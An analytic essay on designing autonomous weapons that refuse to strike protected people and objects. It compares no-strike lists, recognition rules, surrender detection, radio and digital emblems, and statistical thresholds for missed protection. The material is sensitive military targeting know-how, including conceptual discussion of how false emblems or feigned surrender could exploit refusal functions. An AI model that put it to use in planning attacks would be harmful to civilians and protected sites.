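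They favour the short list partly for practical reasons. Engineers can code a few prohibitions into the weapon, and a small onboard computer can apply them with little interpretation, whereas complex learned systems are hard to question or explain. They also worry that commanders who leave difficult judgements to a machine may lose the skill to make them.

The more important argument is that MinAI's errors cannot cause a strike that nobody ordered. MaxAI's can, because it has to balance competing interests and may classify an attack as obligatory. MinAI can only cancel strikes, so if it misses a red cross, the weapon carries out the strike a person ordered, as it would have done without MinAI. This argument is sound as long as people go on choosing targets as carefully as before. It shows that the short list does little harm, but not that it protects many people. The failsafe action also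 needs more thought than it gets in the proposal, because a drone can circle or fly home, but a missile two seconds from impact has no time to do either and will still come down nearby.

The word "unexpected" is meant to deal with cheating. An enemy who paints a red cross on an ammunition store commits perfidy, the war crime of abusing legal protection in order to fight. Galliott and Scholz reply that targeting staff can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that a weapon will not abort because of an emblem already mentioned in its orders. This rightly leaves the decision with people, because a hospital loses its protection only after a warning has gone unheeded. But it also means that MinAI does not protect a site if staff have seen its emblem and wrongly decided that it is fake.

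Another of their replies is weaker. They say that MinAI has no role when someone at the target shoots at the weapon in self-defence, because this is not how a humanitarian object behaves. But a hospital's lawfully armed guards might well fire at a drone diving towards the building.

The biggest limit of the short list is that most protected people carry no symbol. The law defines civilians by exclusion. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) summarises the definition as a description of who may be attacked, after which "all other people are civilians". A list of symbols, sites and gestures cannot express "everyone else". Galliott and Scholz suggest that AI in a guided bomb might have prevented it from hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crossed, but a passenger train displays no protected symbol and is not surrendering. To spare it, the weapon would have to recognise civilian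 trains, and by the same logic buses, markets and people on foot, so the list would no longer be short.

They answer that normal military targeting keeps the remaining risks under control. That is reasonable for a missile that arrives a minute after someone has looked at the target, but not for a weapon that selects its own targets, because nobody has looked at them. Scholz and Galliott also concede, in the conference version of the proposal in *AI in Weapons*, that the recognition tasks on the list range from easy to difficult, and they include the wounded only as a possibility.

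### Refusing by place and refusing by appearance

A weapon can hold fire because of where a target is or what it looks like. A no-strike list records places that forces must not attack, and an exclusion zone extends the protection to the area around them. Galliott and Scholz propose programming the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites into weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses similar limits in weapons that states would build only for defence. These weapons could not deliver their payload while a geographical constraint applied. The paper identifies translating constraints into signals that a weapon can act on as the main unsolved problem.

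Location is the easier signal. A list of coordinates works at night and in smoke, it covers a hospital with no emblem on the roof, and anyone can check whether a particular building is on it. But *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) reports that American forces in Afghanistan and the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen both attacked hospitals on no-strike lists. Most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen happened during short-notice operations, for which the usual planning checks may be unsuitable. A list inside the weapon would help in such operations, because the weapon would check the target even if a hurried crew did not.

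A built-in no-strike list would not help if it was out of date. If a clinic moves from a school to a row of tents five kilometres away, the weapon will still refuse to strike the school, even if enemy troops have moved in, and will treat the tents as unlisted ground. Nothing in the weapon's data reveals either mistake. A no-strike list is also of little use for anything that moves, such as an ambulance, a column of refugees or a soldier with raised hands. The weapon also depends on an accurate position fix, so a navigation error shifts every exclusion zone by the same distance.

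Recognition, by contrast, uses an image that is seconds old, which shows the tents wherever the clinic has put them. But a classifier trained on last year's tents may not recognise this year's. The sensor can also miss the clinic's marking. Devitt and colleagues point out that many modern forces use infrared sensors, which measure heat, and that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using one.

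A designer can let either the list or the classifier block an attack, which protects better than using one alone. The gain is smallest for improvised hospitals, because a unit set up the night before in plain tents is likely to be both missing from the list and hard to recognise.

An entry on a list of protected places should stay until someone establishes that the protected site is no longer there, whereas approval to attack a target should lapse unless somebody renews it. If a hospital's entry were deleted because nobody had confirmed its position for a month, the hospital would lose its protection through a clerical delay. Keeping old entries will cause a growing number of false refusals at abandoned sites, which gives the armed forces a reason to keep the list current.

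*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If jamming leaves it with only the camera, the remaining evidence may not justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. A refusal rule should therefore specify which sources of evidence must be working and what they must show.

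### One requirement in three forms

Take the requirement that a weapon must hold fire on protected people and objects. To write it as a rule, a programmer has to replace facts about the world with things the system can compute. Let $P$ mean that the system has recognised something protected, which could be an emblem, a sign of surrender or a place on the no-strike list. Let $T$ mean that it has recognised a lawful target of a specified type, here a tank, a rocket launcher or an armoured troop carrier. $R$ means that it refuses. The three versions are:

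- Blocklist: $R \iff P$. Refuse if something protected has been recognised, and otherwise proceed.
- Allowlist: $R \iff \neg T$. Refuse unless a specified target has been recognised.
- Combined: $R \iff P \lor \neg T$. Refuse if either of the other rules would.

The symbol $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or". $P$ is false when there is no emblem and when the system fails to see one that is there. The blocklist treats both cases alike. The table applies the rules to two versions of an unmarked ambulance, a marked tent, an unknown vehicle and a tank whose crew is surrendering. None of them is on the no-strike list.

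| What the weapon encounters | $P$ | $T$ | Blocklist | Allowlist | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked ambulance, a converted van | no | no | proceeds | refuses | refuses |
| Unmarked ambulance, a converted troop carrier | no | yes | proceeds | proceeds | proceeds |
| Tent with a red cross, seen in infrared | no | no | proceeds | refuses | refuses |
| Unknown vehicle | no | no | proceeds | refuses | refuses |
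| Tank with its crew visibly surrendering | yes | yes | refuses | proceeds | refuses |

The blocklist fails on every ambulance, tent and unknown vehicle in these examples. The allowlist does far better, but only because its list of targets is narrow. If a commander adds "command tent" to the list and the classifier matches the hospital tent to that type, $T$ becomes true and all three rules let the attack proceed. The combined rule improves on the allowlist only for the tank, which is a lawful type of target but has people on it who have become protected.

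One further condition would help with the infrared problem. Let $V$ mean that the sensor could have shown an emblem or a surrender if there had been one. The rule becomes

$$R \iff P \lor \neg T \lor \neg V$$

and the weapon now refuses whenever it was in no position to see a sign of protection. This would spare the tent that the classifier took for a command post, as well as an armoured ambulance whose red cross does not show up in infrared. It would be expensive, because a weapon with only a heat sensor would refuse nearly every target that might carry a painted emblem, and its users would have to fit a second sensor or send a different weapon.

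Even this version would not refuse to attack an unmarked ambulance built on a troop carrier, because the sensor works, there is no emblem to see, and the vehicle is of the listed type. Unless the ambulance sends a signal or someone reports its position, the only remedy is to take troop carriers off the list.

The published designs differ mainly in who supplies $T$. In the governor, software decides whether the target is lawful, while in MinAI a person decides before launch and the weapon applies only the blocklist. A blocklist is much less dangerous when a person has already made that decision, because the unknown vehicle in the table would be safe unless somebody had ordered an attack on it. If a designer removes the person but keeps the MinAI software, the weapon will behave as shown in the worst column of the table.

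For people, $T$ could describe conduct. Where fighters wear no uniform, the law often requires soldiers to hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* suggests that a cautious program could do the same, treating everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence otherwise, such as a person aiming a weapon at friendly troops. This would be an allowlist for people, and it would spare most civilians without requiring them to display a symbol. Its weakness is that the program must recognize weapons reliably. In a hypothetical case from the same article, a drone is expected to kill three to five civilians in an enemy headquarters because it mistakes brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

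### Surrender

Surrender is the hardest entry on MinAI's list to recognise. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, grants for the sake of argument that machines can tell tanks from lorries, and asks whether they could tell that a tank's crew has surrendered. He sees two difficulties. The machine has to recognise what people are doing, which is harder than recognising what is there. The signals also vary between countries and types of unit, so the observer has to work out what people mean by them.

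Sparrow breaks the meaning of surrender down into three intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves in the enemy's power, intend the enemy to see this, and intend to make it so plain that failing to see it would be unreasonable. A soldier might fake all of this, in which case it can be lawful to attack someone who appears to be surrendering. Sparrow thinks that telling a real surrender from a false one will be extremely difficult for a machine.

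*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law requires only a clear expression of intent to surrender. This works for raised hands on open ground, but less well where the conventions are unsettled. For example, the article says that aircraft can surrender by waggling their wings, while Sparrow says that air combat has no widely agreed signal. A programmer can hardly be expected to code a signal when specialists disagree about whether it exists.

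Much of the difficulty Sparrow raises disappears, however, if the weapon only has to refuse. A weapon that holds fire whenever soldiers appear to surrender must still recognize the gesture, but it does not need to know whether they are faking, as it would before attacking them. Sparrow notes that troops could exploit this by raising their hands each time the weapon came near and going back to fighting when it left. Video of the trick would help in prosecuting it, provided the weapon could transmit the footage before being destroyed.

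Surrender also requires more than holding fire. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, published by DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, divides surrender into an attempt, its processing by the other side and its completion. A weapon can respond to the attempt, but it cannot take prisoners. Sparrow notes that soldiers who surrender to a machine may be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time if nobody comes to collect them. Commanders might then regard every surrender to a machine as a trick, which Sparrow thinks would be disastrous.

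Sparrow considers four ways around the problem:

- A human could approve each attack. This works only while communications do, and gives up much of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive.
- The weapon could attack only uncrewed machines, or only forces that are firing at that moment. Soldiers would quickly learn to stop firing when it approached, which has some military value but rules out many missions.
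- Troops could carry radio beacons that signal surrender. Irregular fighters would seldom have them, and anyone who lost a beacon would lose the means to surrender.
- Armed forces could confine the weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise, such as attacks on submerged submarines.

Sparrow prefers the last option, while accepting that it would severely limit where the weapons could operate. It is a restriction on use, and no software can provide it.

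Sparrow offers three standards for how well a machine must recognize surrender: what soldiers actually achieve in war, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. A machine that met the lowest standard would be no more likely than a soldier in the same role to attack people who had surrendered, and one that exceeded it would save some of their lives. But soldiers are sometimes negligent, and Sparrow sees no obvious reason to set the requirement low enough to allow for that negligence.

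A weapon's need to recognise surrender also depends on how long ago a person checked the targets. Sparrow describes a weapon as on a tight leash when a person sees that none of the possible targets is surrendering and launches it to arrive soon afterwards. Such a weapon hardly needs to recognise surrender. A weapon on a long leash might strike weeks later at a ship that nobody had in view at launch. Sparrow is undecided about whether using such a weapon could be ethical if it could not recognise surrender. The risk of attacking a unit that has surrendered since launch grows with the number of units that fit the target profile. Long-leash missions therefore have the greatest need for a refusal function, but it is also hardest to build for them.

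### Whether refusal makes a weapon acceptable

Some critics would object to a refusal function even if it worked. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that military AI has helped to make systematic killing look like a desirable way to fight. In their view, making killing a technical process encourages everyone involved to devalue the people targeted, which puts restraints on force at risk. Elke Schwarz, in Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, says that the ethical justifications for such weapons do not survive scrutiny. On this view, a feature that spares hospitals can make a weapon seem acceptable even though nobody should use it.

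A list of legal prohibitions also omits restraint that the law does not require. Devitt retells a story from the former American soldier Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan realised that a young girl herding goats was reporting its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not target her, although a machine following the law might have. Shany and Shereshevsky, in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, observe that the debate has concentrated on whether machines can comply with the law. Nobody can list in advance every case in which a decent soldier would decline to fire, though a programmer could add a rule that spares children.

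Galliott and Scholz answer the critics by pointing out that guided missiles already hit protected buildings, and that a ban on AI in weapons would also ban software that could make the missiles turn away. Devitt and colleagues similarly assume that AI will be used on the battlefield and ask how to reduce the harm. The argument is strong for a missile that someone would have launched anyway, because leaving out the software would not prevent the launch and would leave people in a hospital worse off.

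The reply fails if the software leads commanders to launch so much more often that the added launches outweigh the lower risk of each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 launches each carry a 4 per cent risk of hitting something protected, so 4 such strikes are expected. A refusal function that halves the risk lowers the expected number to 2. If commanders then feel able to launch 300 times, often in places they would previously have avoided, the expected number rises to 6, and more protected people die even though the function works as specified.

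*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues against this conclusion. If the law permits bombing a headquarters, the paper reasons, it must also permit a drone that would kill fewer of the civilians inside, and may even require it. That holds if the drone replaces the bomb, but the drone adds deaths if there would otherwise have been no attack. Armed forces could guard against this by making commanders justify each launch as if the weapon had no refusal function. They would then have to forgo some lawful attacks that the function would have made safe enough, even when the weapon was reliable. In return, the function could only spare people from attacks that were already justified without it. The rule would also fit the ICRC's position that a technical safeguard does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

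## Signals that tell a machine someone is protected

A rule based on appearance cannot distinguish an armoured ambulance built on a troop carrier from an ordinary troop carrier unless the sensor picks up the ambulance's red cross. The ambulance's crew could instead identify it by light, radio or a signed message. The weapon would then not have to infer the vehicle's status from its shape, but it would need a way to check that the signal was genuine.

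### Where painted emblems fail

The red cross dates from 1864, and its designers kept it simple partly so that troops could reproduce it quickly with whatever they had. Devitt and colleagues list night, dust, cloud and infrared sensors among the things that can keep it from being seen. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph of two British FV434 armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics. The vehicles differ in little more than a few small emblems, and would look identical on camera at low resolution or with the emblems covered.

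*Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) reports that most humanitarian medical organisations use their own logos instead of the red cross, even where they could get permission to use it. An attacker who can reasonably understand what such a logo means owes the organisation the same protection, but a classifier trained only on the red cross, crescent and crystal would miss the logo.

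ICRC advisers D'Cunha and Vignati (2026) write in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that the organisation had recognised by the 1970s that a visual sign was no longer enough. Additional Protocol I therefore added light and radio signals, which some medical ships and aircraft use today. For example, a medical aircraft shows a flashing blue light at night. But anyone can fit a blue light, so newer proposals add a way to check who is sending the signal.

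### A radio emblem for hospitals and vehicles

Hinck and colleagues propose a "cross-frequency" emblem, which would use several parts of the radio spectrum so that different sensors could detect it at different ranges. For a hospital, it would work as follows:

1. A beacon at the hospital constantly sends a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is relative to the hospital.
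3. The weapon queries a database to check that a protected site is registered at that position and that the code is authentic.
4. It sends a radio signal to an electronic tag at the hospital and waits for the tag to answer.
5. When the answer arrives, the weapon breaks off the attack and leaves the protected zone.

The code would rely on digital certificates, which web browsers use to check that a website is genuine. A trusted organisation signs a statement that the code belongs to the hospital, and the weapon checks the signature. A standard certificate is one or two kilobytes and a simple tag holds about one, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate.

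The German defence ministry funded this work. The emblem is still a concept, and Hinck and colleagues report no trials. Every new weapon would need the receivers, and states would have to refit or retire older weapons.

The design also depends on every check working. Suppose that the beacon, the database and the tag each work on 90 per cent of approaches, independently. A weapon that requires all three would then fail to confirm a real hospital on about 27 per cent of approaches ($1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$). If any one of them were enough, it would fail once in a thousand approaches, but someone faking protected status would only have to imitate the easiest signal. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a person. Where no person is reachable, the legal presumption for doubtful cases favours refusing, because a partly confirmed hospital signal is at least a reason for doubt.

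Vehicles are harder to protect because a database cannot list a fixed position for them. Hinck and colleagues propose short-range tags for armoured ambulances, since a long-range beacon would also reveal the vehicle to the enemy. Medics on foot cannot carry a radar beacon. They also suggest putting up field hospitals in the shape of a large cross, so that missiles that navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map could recognise them. The cross, unlike the beacon, would need no power.

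### Whiteflag, a shared message system

Whiteflag is a set of rules for sending messages about protected sites, emergencies and other conditions in a war zone. A hospital could use it to report its location to both armies at once. The messages go onto a blockchain, a shared record that many parties keep copies of, which makes entries hard to alter or delete. Whiteflag doesn't require a trusted third party or particular software.

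A receiver can check who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but this doesn't establish that the message is true. The sender may be a genuine aid agency that got the coordinates wrong, or a genuine army lying about a depot. Devitt and colleagues, who include one of Whiteflag's developers, would therefore compare each message with other sources, such as satellite images. They would give more weight to agreement between sources that have little in common, since ten reports from one organisation may all repeat the same error.

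Whiteflag is further along than the radio emblem. Devitt and colleagues rate it 5 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, based on simulation tests in 2018. At that level the technology works and looks useful but still needs operational trials and safe integration into military systems. A message protects a hospital only if it reaches the weapon or the people directing it, and communications often fail in war zones. Whiteflag is therefore more likely to improve the no-strike list before launch than to stop a missile in its last seconds of flight.

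### The digital emblem protects computers

The best-supported project, the ICRC's digital emblem, would mark servers, patient records and other computer systems as off limits to cyberattack. It would not help a drone identify which tent is the operating theatre, although it is often mistaken for a solution to the drone problem.

The ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM, after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. ADEM sends a signed statement that a given system is protected, through channels such as the domain name system, the internet's address book. The recipient checks the signature and whether a competent authority has authorised the sender. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) points out that a dishonest administrator could copy such a fixed statement onto an unauthorised machine, or route an unprotected machine's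 traffic through a protected one. The paper proposes that the device itself should generate a fresh proof each time.

On 9 July 2026, the ICRC presented in Geneva a prototype digital emblem it had developed with ETH Zurich. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national Red Cross societies have tested it and that further testing and refinement will take several years. States would also have to write the emblem into law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer.

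Technical standards for digital emblems are at an early stage. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, started work on them in July 2025. Its charter, in the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, requires it to settle the requirements first, then the overall architecture, and then a protocol. The group had planned a final round of comments on the requirements for November 2025, but the chairs' slides (IETF, 2026) show that it was still handling those comments on 23 July 2026 and only starting to discuss the architecture. Linker (2026) has submitted *ADEM Core Specification*, a draft of the ICRC's preferred design, but the group had not adopted it by July. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, plans a technical report for January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

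None of this work yet gives a weapon a signal it could detect. The group's charter requires each emblem to identify what it marks by an internet domain name, which a tent does not have. Fainchtein and colleagues mention a possible extension that would tie an emblem to an object by location, for example through a chip attached to it, but leave this to future work.

### Checking without warning the target

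The digital emblem is for computers, but its requirements also show a problem with the radio emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues reason that armed forces will look for emblems only if they are confident that targets cannot fake them and that looking does not give away an imminent attack. Checking for an emblem must therefore be undetectable, as it is with a cross painted on a roof, because the people inside the building cannot tell who is looking at it.

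The radio emblem fails this test at step 4, where the weapon sends a signal to the hospital. Hinck and colleagues count the exchange as a benefit because it could give people up to 30 seconds to leave the building. But a commander who suspects the emblem is false might switch the check off to avoid warning an enemy post that a missile is coming. A weapon that only received signals would not give this warning, but it would lose the tag's confirmation that the signal comes from the registered site.

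The proposals also disagree about who should vouch for an emblem. Hinck and colleagues prefer a central, neutral authority, and say that the ICRC already plays this role for the traditional emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati, who work at the ICRC, say that the physical emblem has no central control and that the digital one must have none either. Under their proposal, each state or party to a conflict would authorise its own medical services.

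A central authority would give a weapon one signature to trust and could revoke misused emblems. It would also be a single point of failure, and warring states would have to agree on its decisions. Under the ICRC's approach, an army checking an enemy hospital may find only the enemy government's signature. That signature proves who takes responsibility for the claim that the hospital is protected, which helps if the claim is false, but it may not reassure a suspicious commander.

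### False signals and perfidy

Perfidy requires intent to betray the enemy's trust in someone's legal protection, and Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids it only when someone uses it to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Putting a false signal on an ammunition store still breaks a separate ban on misusing the emblem, even if the signal harms nobody.

Hinck and colleagues point out that a false radio signal would be more tempting than a false painted cross because it could stop an attack automatically. Even if the weapon only paused for a person to decide, the delay would give the side under attack time to defend itself. The misuse would also be harder to prove, since nobody can photograph a radio code and the operator might never learn that the weapon had turned away. If the signal deceived only software, it is unclear whose trust the sender betrayed. Devitt and colleagues suggest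 new legal restrictions on deliberately triggering a refusal in this way.

Authentication makes forgery harder, but cannot stop a legitimate holder from misusing an emblem or a thief from stealing the code. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore call for safeguards such as revocation or credentials that expire quickly. For physical units, expiry carries the same danger as deleting old entries from a no-strike list, because a hospital that has lost its connection cannot renew its credential. Hinck and colleagues also mention revoking every emblem of an offending party, which would invalidate the emblems of its genuine hospitals as well as the false ones. In both cases, the genuine hospitals would keep their legal protection, so a weapon should refer the decision to a person when an emblem has expired or been revoked, and never treat that as evidence of a lawful target.

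### Telling an attacker where the hospital is

A signal that marks a hospital for armies trying to avoid it also helps any army that wants to attack it. Devitt and colleagues cite New York Times reporting that Russia and Syria deliberately attacked medical facilities. An attacker that intends to obey the law may still fail to use the information, as when American forces struck the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its staff had reported its position.

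In Swissinfo, the ICRC's Laurent Gisel makes the case for visibility. When states adopted the red cross in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more attacks, but Gisel says the opposite happened. This is encouraging, but a radar beacon could reveal a hospital from hundreds of kilometres away, much farther than a painted cross can be seen.

Devitt and colleagues note that Whiteflag users can encrypt messages so that only trusted recipients can read them. An encrypted message can prevent a mistake by a trusted army, but not by an army that cannot read it, and the enemy's army is often the one most likely to strike.

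Fainchtein and colleagues instead require that a protected system's operators be able to remove its emblem when they judge that the risks outweigh the benefits, without leaving any way for outsiders to discover that it was ever there. Whiteflag's permanent record conflicts with this unless the messages are encrypted, but it also helps investigators show that a warning existed before a strike. Whether a hospital should keep its signal on depends on whether a mistaken or a deliberate strike is the greater danger, and its staff can usually judge this better than a distant standards body. They can choose safely only if switching off the signal does not count against them.

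### Why silence proves so little

Even if some hospitals transmit a signal that identifies them as protected, an object that transmits nothing may still be protected. Suppose an area has 60 protected objects and 40 lawful targets, and 15 of the protected objects transmit the signal while no lawful target does. Of the 85 silent objects, 45 are protected, so silence lowers the chance that an object is protected only from 60 to 53 per cent.

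As more protected objects transmit signals, it becomes more tempting to infer that a silent object is unprotected. If 57 of the 60 protected objects transmitted, only 3 of the 43 silent objects, or 7 per cent, would be protected. Those three might be a clinic without electricity, an ambulance with a broken tag and a hospital whose signal the enemy is jamming. All three would still have full legal protection, but the wider use of signals would have put them in more danger.

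If the protected sites in its training data usually transmitted a signal, a learned classifier could tend to treat silence as a feature of lawful targets, even though no one programmed it to. A designer can reduce this risk by keeping the signal out of the classifier's inputs and using it only as a separate veto. The system would then refuse a target that sent a valid signal, and the lack of a signal would not affect the classification.

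Hinck and colleagues also describe a scheme in which manufacturers would put a radio tag on every portable weapon, and attacking systems would spare anyone without a tag. This follows the legal presumption much more closely, but every manufacturer and army would have to cooperate, including in refitting all existing weapons. Soldiers would also have to accept a device that might help the enemy track them. A wounded soldier lying beside a tagged rifle would still register as armed. Hinck and colleagues suggest that software could learn to recognise injury from how the tags move, citing a system that used tags to detect unusual behaviour by elderly people at home, but the tag of a soldier lying still in an ambush might move in much the same way as that of a wounded one.

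### Whom a signal can serve

Signals work best for permanent hospitals, which have electricity, a fixed position and an authority that can vouch for them. Cultural sites and dams share these advantages. A field hospital can also use a beacon if someone updates its registered position after each move. Medical ships and aircraft already use light and radio signals, and a short-range tag could identify an armoured ambulance that cameras cannot distinguish from a troop carrier.

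Surrender beacons help only people who have one, as Sparrow pointed out. But Devitt and colleagues suggest that beacons or text messages might have saved Iraqi soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War, and a unit with a radio and a commander could plausibly use such a system.

Most civilians have no protective emblem to transmit. The red cross is reserved for medical and certain humanitarian services, and no authority could certify everyone who is not a fighter. Devitt and colleagues propose letting civilians send reports through a shared network, possibly anonymously, since a message could expose its sender to attack. People without a phone or a charged battery still could not send reports. Hinck and colleagues warn that tracking people to protect them could become constant surveillance.

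A soldier may be wounded only seconds before a drone arrives, too late for anyone to register the soldier's new status or switch on a beacon. The weapon can then spare that soldier only if it recognises the injury from its own sensors or refuses to attack people it cannot assess.

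## What statistical theory can guarantee about missed protection

When a drone encounters a wounded soldier without a beacon, or a clinic without a transmitter, its decision depends on a score and a threshold. Engineers can use statistical theory to set the threshold for a given weighting of the two possible errors, attacking a protected target and sparing a lawful one. They can also use it to calculate how many protected cases they must collect before they can guarantee anything about the miss rate, which is the share of protected cases that the weapon would attack. Some guarantees are impossible however good the classifier is.

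### A threshold from the costs of the two errors

Let $p$ be the probability that a target is protected, given what the sensor shows. Let $M$ be the cost of a missed protection and $F$ the cost of a false refusal, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Proceeding has an expected cost of $pM$, and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. Proceeding is the cheaper choice only when

$$pM < (1-p)F, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{F}{F+M}$$

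If a missed protection is a thousand times worse than a false refusal, the highest acceptable probability that a target is protected is 1/1001, or about 0.1 per cent. The weapon may then attack a tent only if at least about 999 in every 1,000 tents that look like it are lawful targets.

The idea of declining to answer when an answer is too risky goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining, which is the same whatever the true class. If a refusal carried a loss of $F$ even when the target was protected, perhaps because the drone has used its fuel either way, the limit would be $F/M$ instead of $F/(F+M)$. The difference is negligible when $M$ is a thousand times $F$.

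The value of $p$ is a bigger problem. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Small errors in $p$ matter most near zero, where this rule operates. If a classifier gives a tent a protected score of 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01, it is wrong by less than one percentage point, but the risk of attacking a protected target would be ten times what the weapon's designers intended.

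The score also depends on the mix of training images. Suppose half of them showed protected objects, and the drone flies over an area where nine in ten candidates are protected. The odds that a tent is protected are then nine times what the score implies, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a probability of about 0.009. An engineer can correct for this only by knowing the local base rate.

### Whether anyone may set those costs

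One practical objection is that meaningful costs are hard to work out in many applications, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) observe in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They give the example of deciding when a car's autopilot should disengage. The costs are even harder to work out for weapons. $M$ might be the cost of destroying an empty clinic or a ward with sixty patients, and $F$ might be the cost of sparing a parked lorry or a headquarters directing an ongoing attack. A ratio fixed before launch averages over strikes that have little in common, while one that follows the apparent value of each target is circular in the same way as a sliding scale of certainty.

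A planner can also easily fill in the costs inconsistently, for instance by counting the lost military advantage as a cost of refusing and again as a benefit of proceeding. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains when a table of costs is reasonable and how to avoid one that is economically incoherent.

The objection in principle is that the law forbids attacking a hospital, even in exchange for a thousand command posts. The attacker would choose both $F$ and $M$ but bear only $F$, while the people in the hospital bear $M$. The ICRC's view that nobody can reduce a person's status to numerical values applies fully here.

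Yet every threshold on a reliable probability implies a ratio, whether or not anyone chose it. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{M}{F} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

for a weapon that refuses when the probability is at or above $t$. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad. A threshold of 0.7, one of those in the dusk-tent example, treats sparing a command post as more than twice as bad as striking a field hospital. Few commanders would defend that in public, but an engineer could easily set 0.7 without noticing what it implies. The ratio is therefore worth calculating as a check, even for someone who thinks it is the wrong way to choose the threshold.

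### Limiting missed protection first

In Neyman–Pearson classification, the user sets a maximum rate $\alpha$ for the worse error and then looks for the rule that makes the other error as rare as possible (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016, *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*). For a weapon, this means limiting missed protection to, say, 0.1 per cent of protected cases and refusing as few lawful targets as that limit allows. The resulting rule is still a threshold on a score, but the user does not have to assign a weight to either error.

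The limit $\alpha$ is also a value judgement, but a minister can state it in one sentence and a parliament can debate it. It also applies to protected objects as a group, however many lawful targets surround them. A cost-based rule lacks this property. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which the priority class, whose errors matter most, is half as common as the other class. A rule that minimises the total number of errors misclassifies 25.7 per cent of the priority class, because that class has fewer cases to get wrong. The Neyman–Pearson rule keeps this error rate at 5 per cent whatever the proportions of the two classes.

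Similarly, a weapon whose threshold minimizes expected loss would protect each hospital less reliably where hospitals are rare. This reasoning is consistent, since fewer hospitals are at risk, but it is hard to reconcile with a law that gives the only hospital in a district the same protection as one of twenty.

A strict limit can cause a great many false refusals. Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. Tong and colleagues simulate this with the two groups' averages two standard deviations apart. The table gives the share of lawful targets that the best possible rule would refuse at that distance, and the share it would refuse if a better sensor doubled the distance.

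| Limit on missed protection | Lawful targets refused, averages 2 standard deviations apart | Lawful targets refused, averages 4 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 1% |
| 1% | 63% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 18% |

Adjusting the threshold cannot improve on these figures. With the weaker sensor, a weapon that misses one protected case in a thousand refuses six out of seven lawful targets, so its users would probably not deploy it. The same limit is tolerable with the better sensor.

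Some of the overlap may be impossible for any sensor to resolve, as when a hospital and a command post produce identical readings. Statisticians call the resulting error irreducible. If one in ten tents with a given reading is a hospital, the weapon can attack all ten or spare all ten, and choosing at random would only strike both kinds at the same rate. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, note that when two groups overlap substantially, even an "oracle" that knows exactly how each group's readings are distributed may be unable to keep both errors within their limits if it must classify every case. For a tent whose status depends on what people are doing inside, only outside information, such as a report that it is a hospital, can reduce the error.

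### The same weapon in two places

A limit on missed protection restricts how often a classifier fails to recognize protected objects. A commander about to launch also wants to know how likely each strike is to hit something protected, which can vary greatly between places even if both of the classifier's error rates stay the same.

Suppose a weapon misses 1 per cent of protected cases and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of lawful targets. It encounters 10,000 candidates in each of two areas.

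| | Area where 20% are protected | Area where 90% are protected |
|---|---|---|
| Protected candidates | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Protected candidates attacked | 20 | 90 |
| Lawful targets | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Lawful targets attacked | 7,600 | 950 |
| Total attacked | 7,620 | 1,040 |
| Protected share of those attacked | 0.26% | 8.7% |

In the first area, about one strike in 380 hits something protected. In the second, more than one in twelve does, which would fail even a requirement of 95 per cent certainty for each strike. The share is higher because the weapon encounters far more protected objects and far fewer lawful targets there, although it is equally accurate in both areas.

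Engineers would have to cut the miss rate 36-fold, from 1 per cent to about 0.028 per cent, to bring the protected share in the second area back down to 0.26 per cent without refusing more lawful targets. A commander can therefore learn little about the risk of a particular strike from a manufacturer's statement that a weapon recognises 99 per cent of protected objects. The commander also needs an estimate of the base rate, which is highest in places such as towns, where a mistake would do the most harm.

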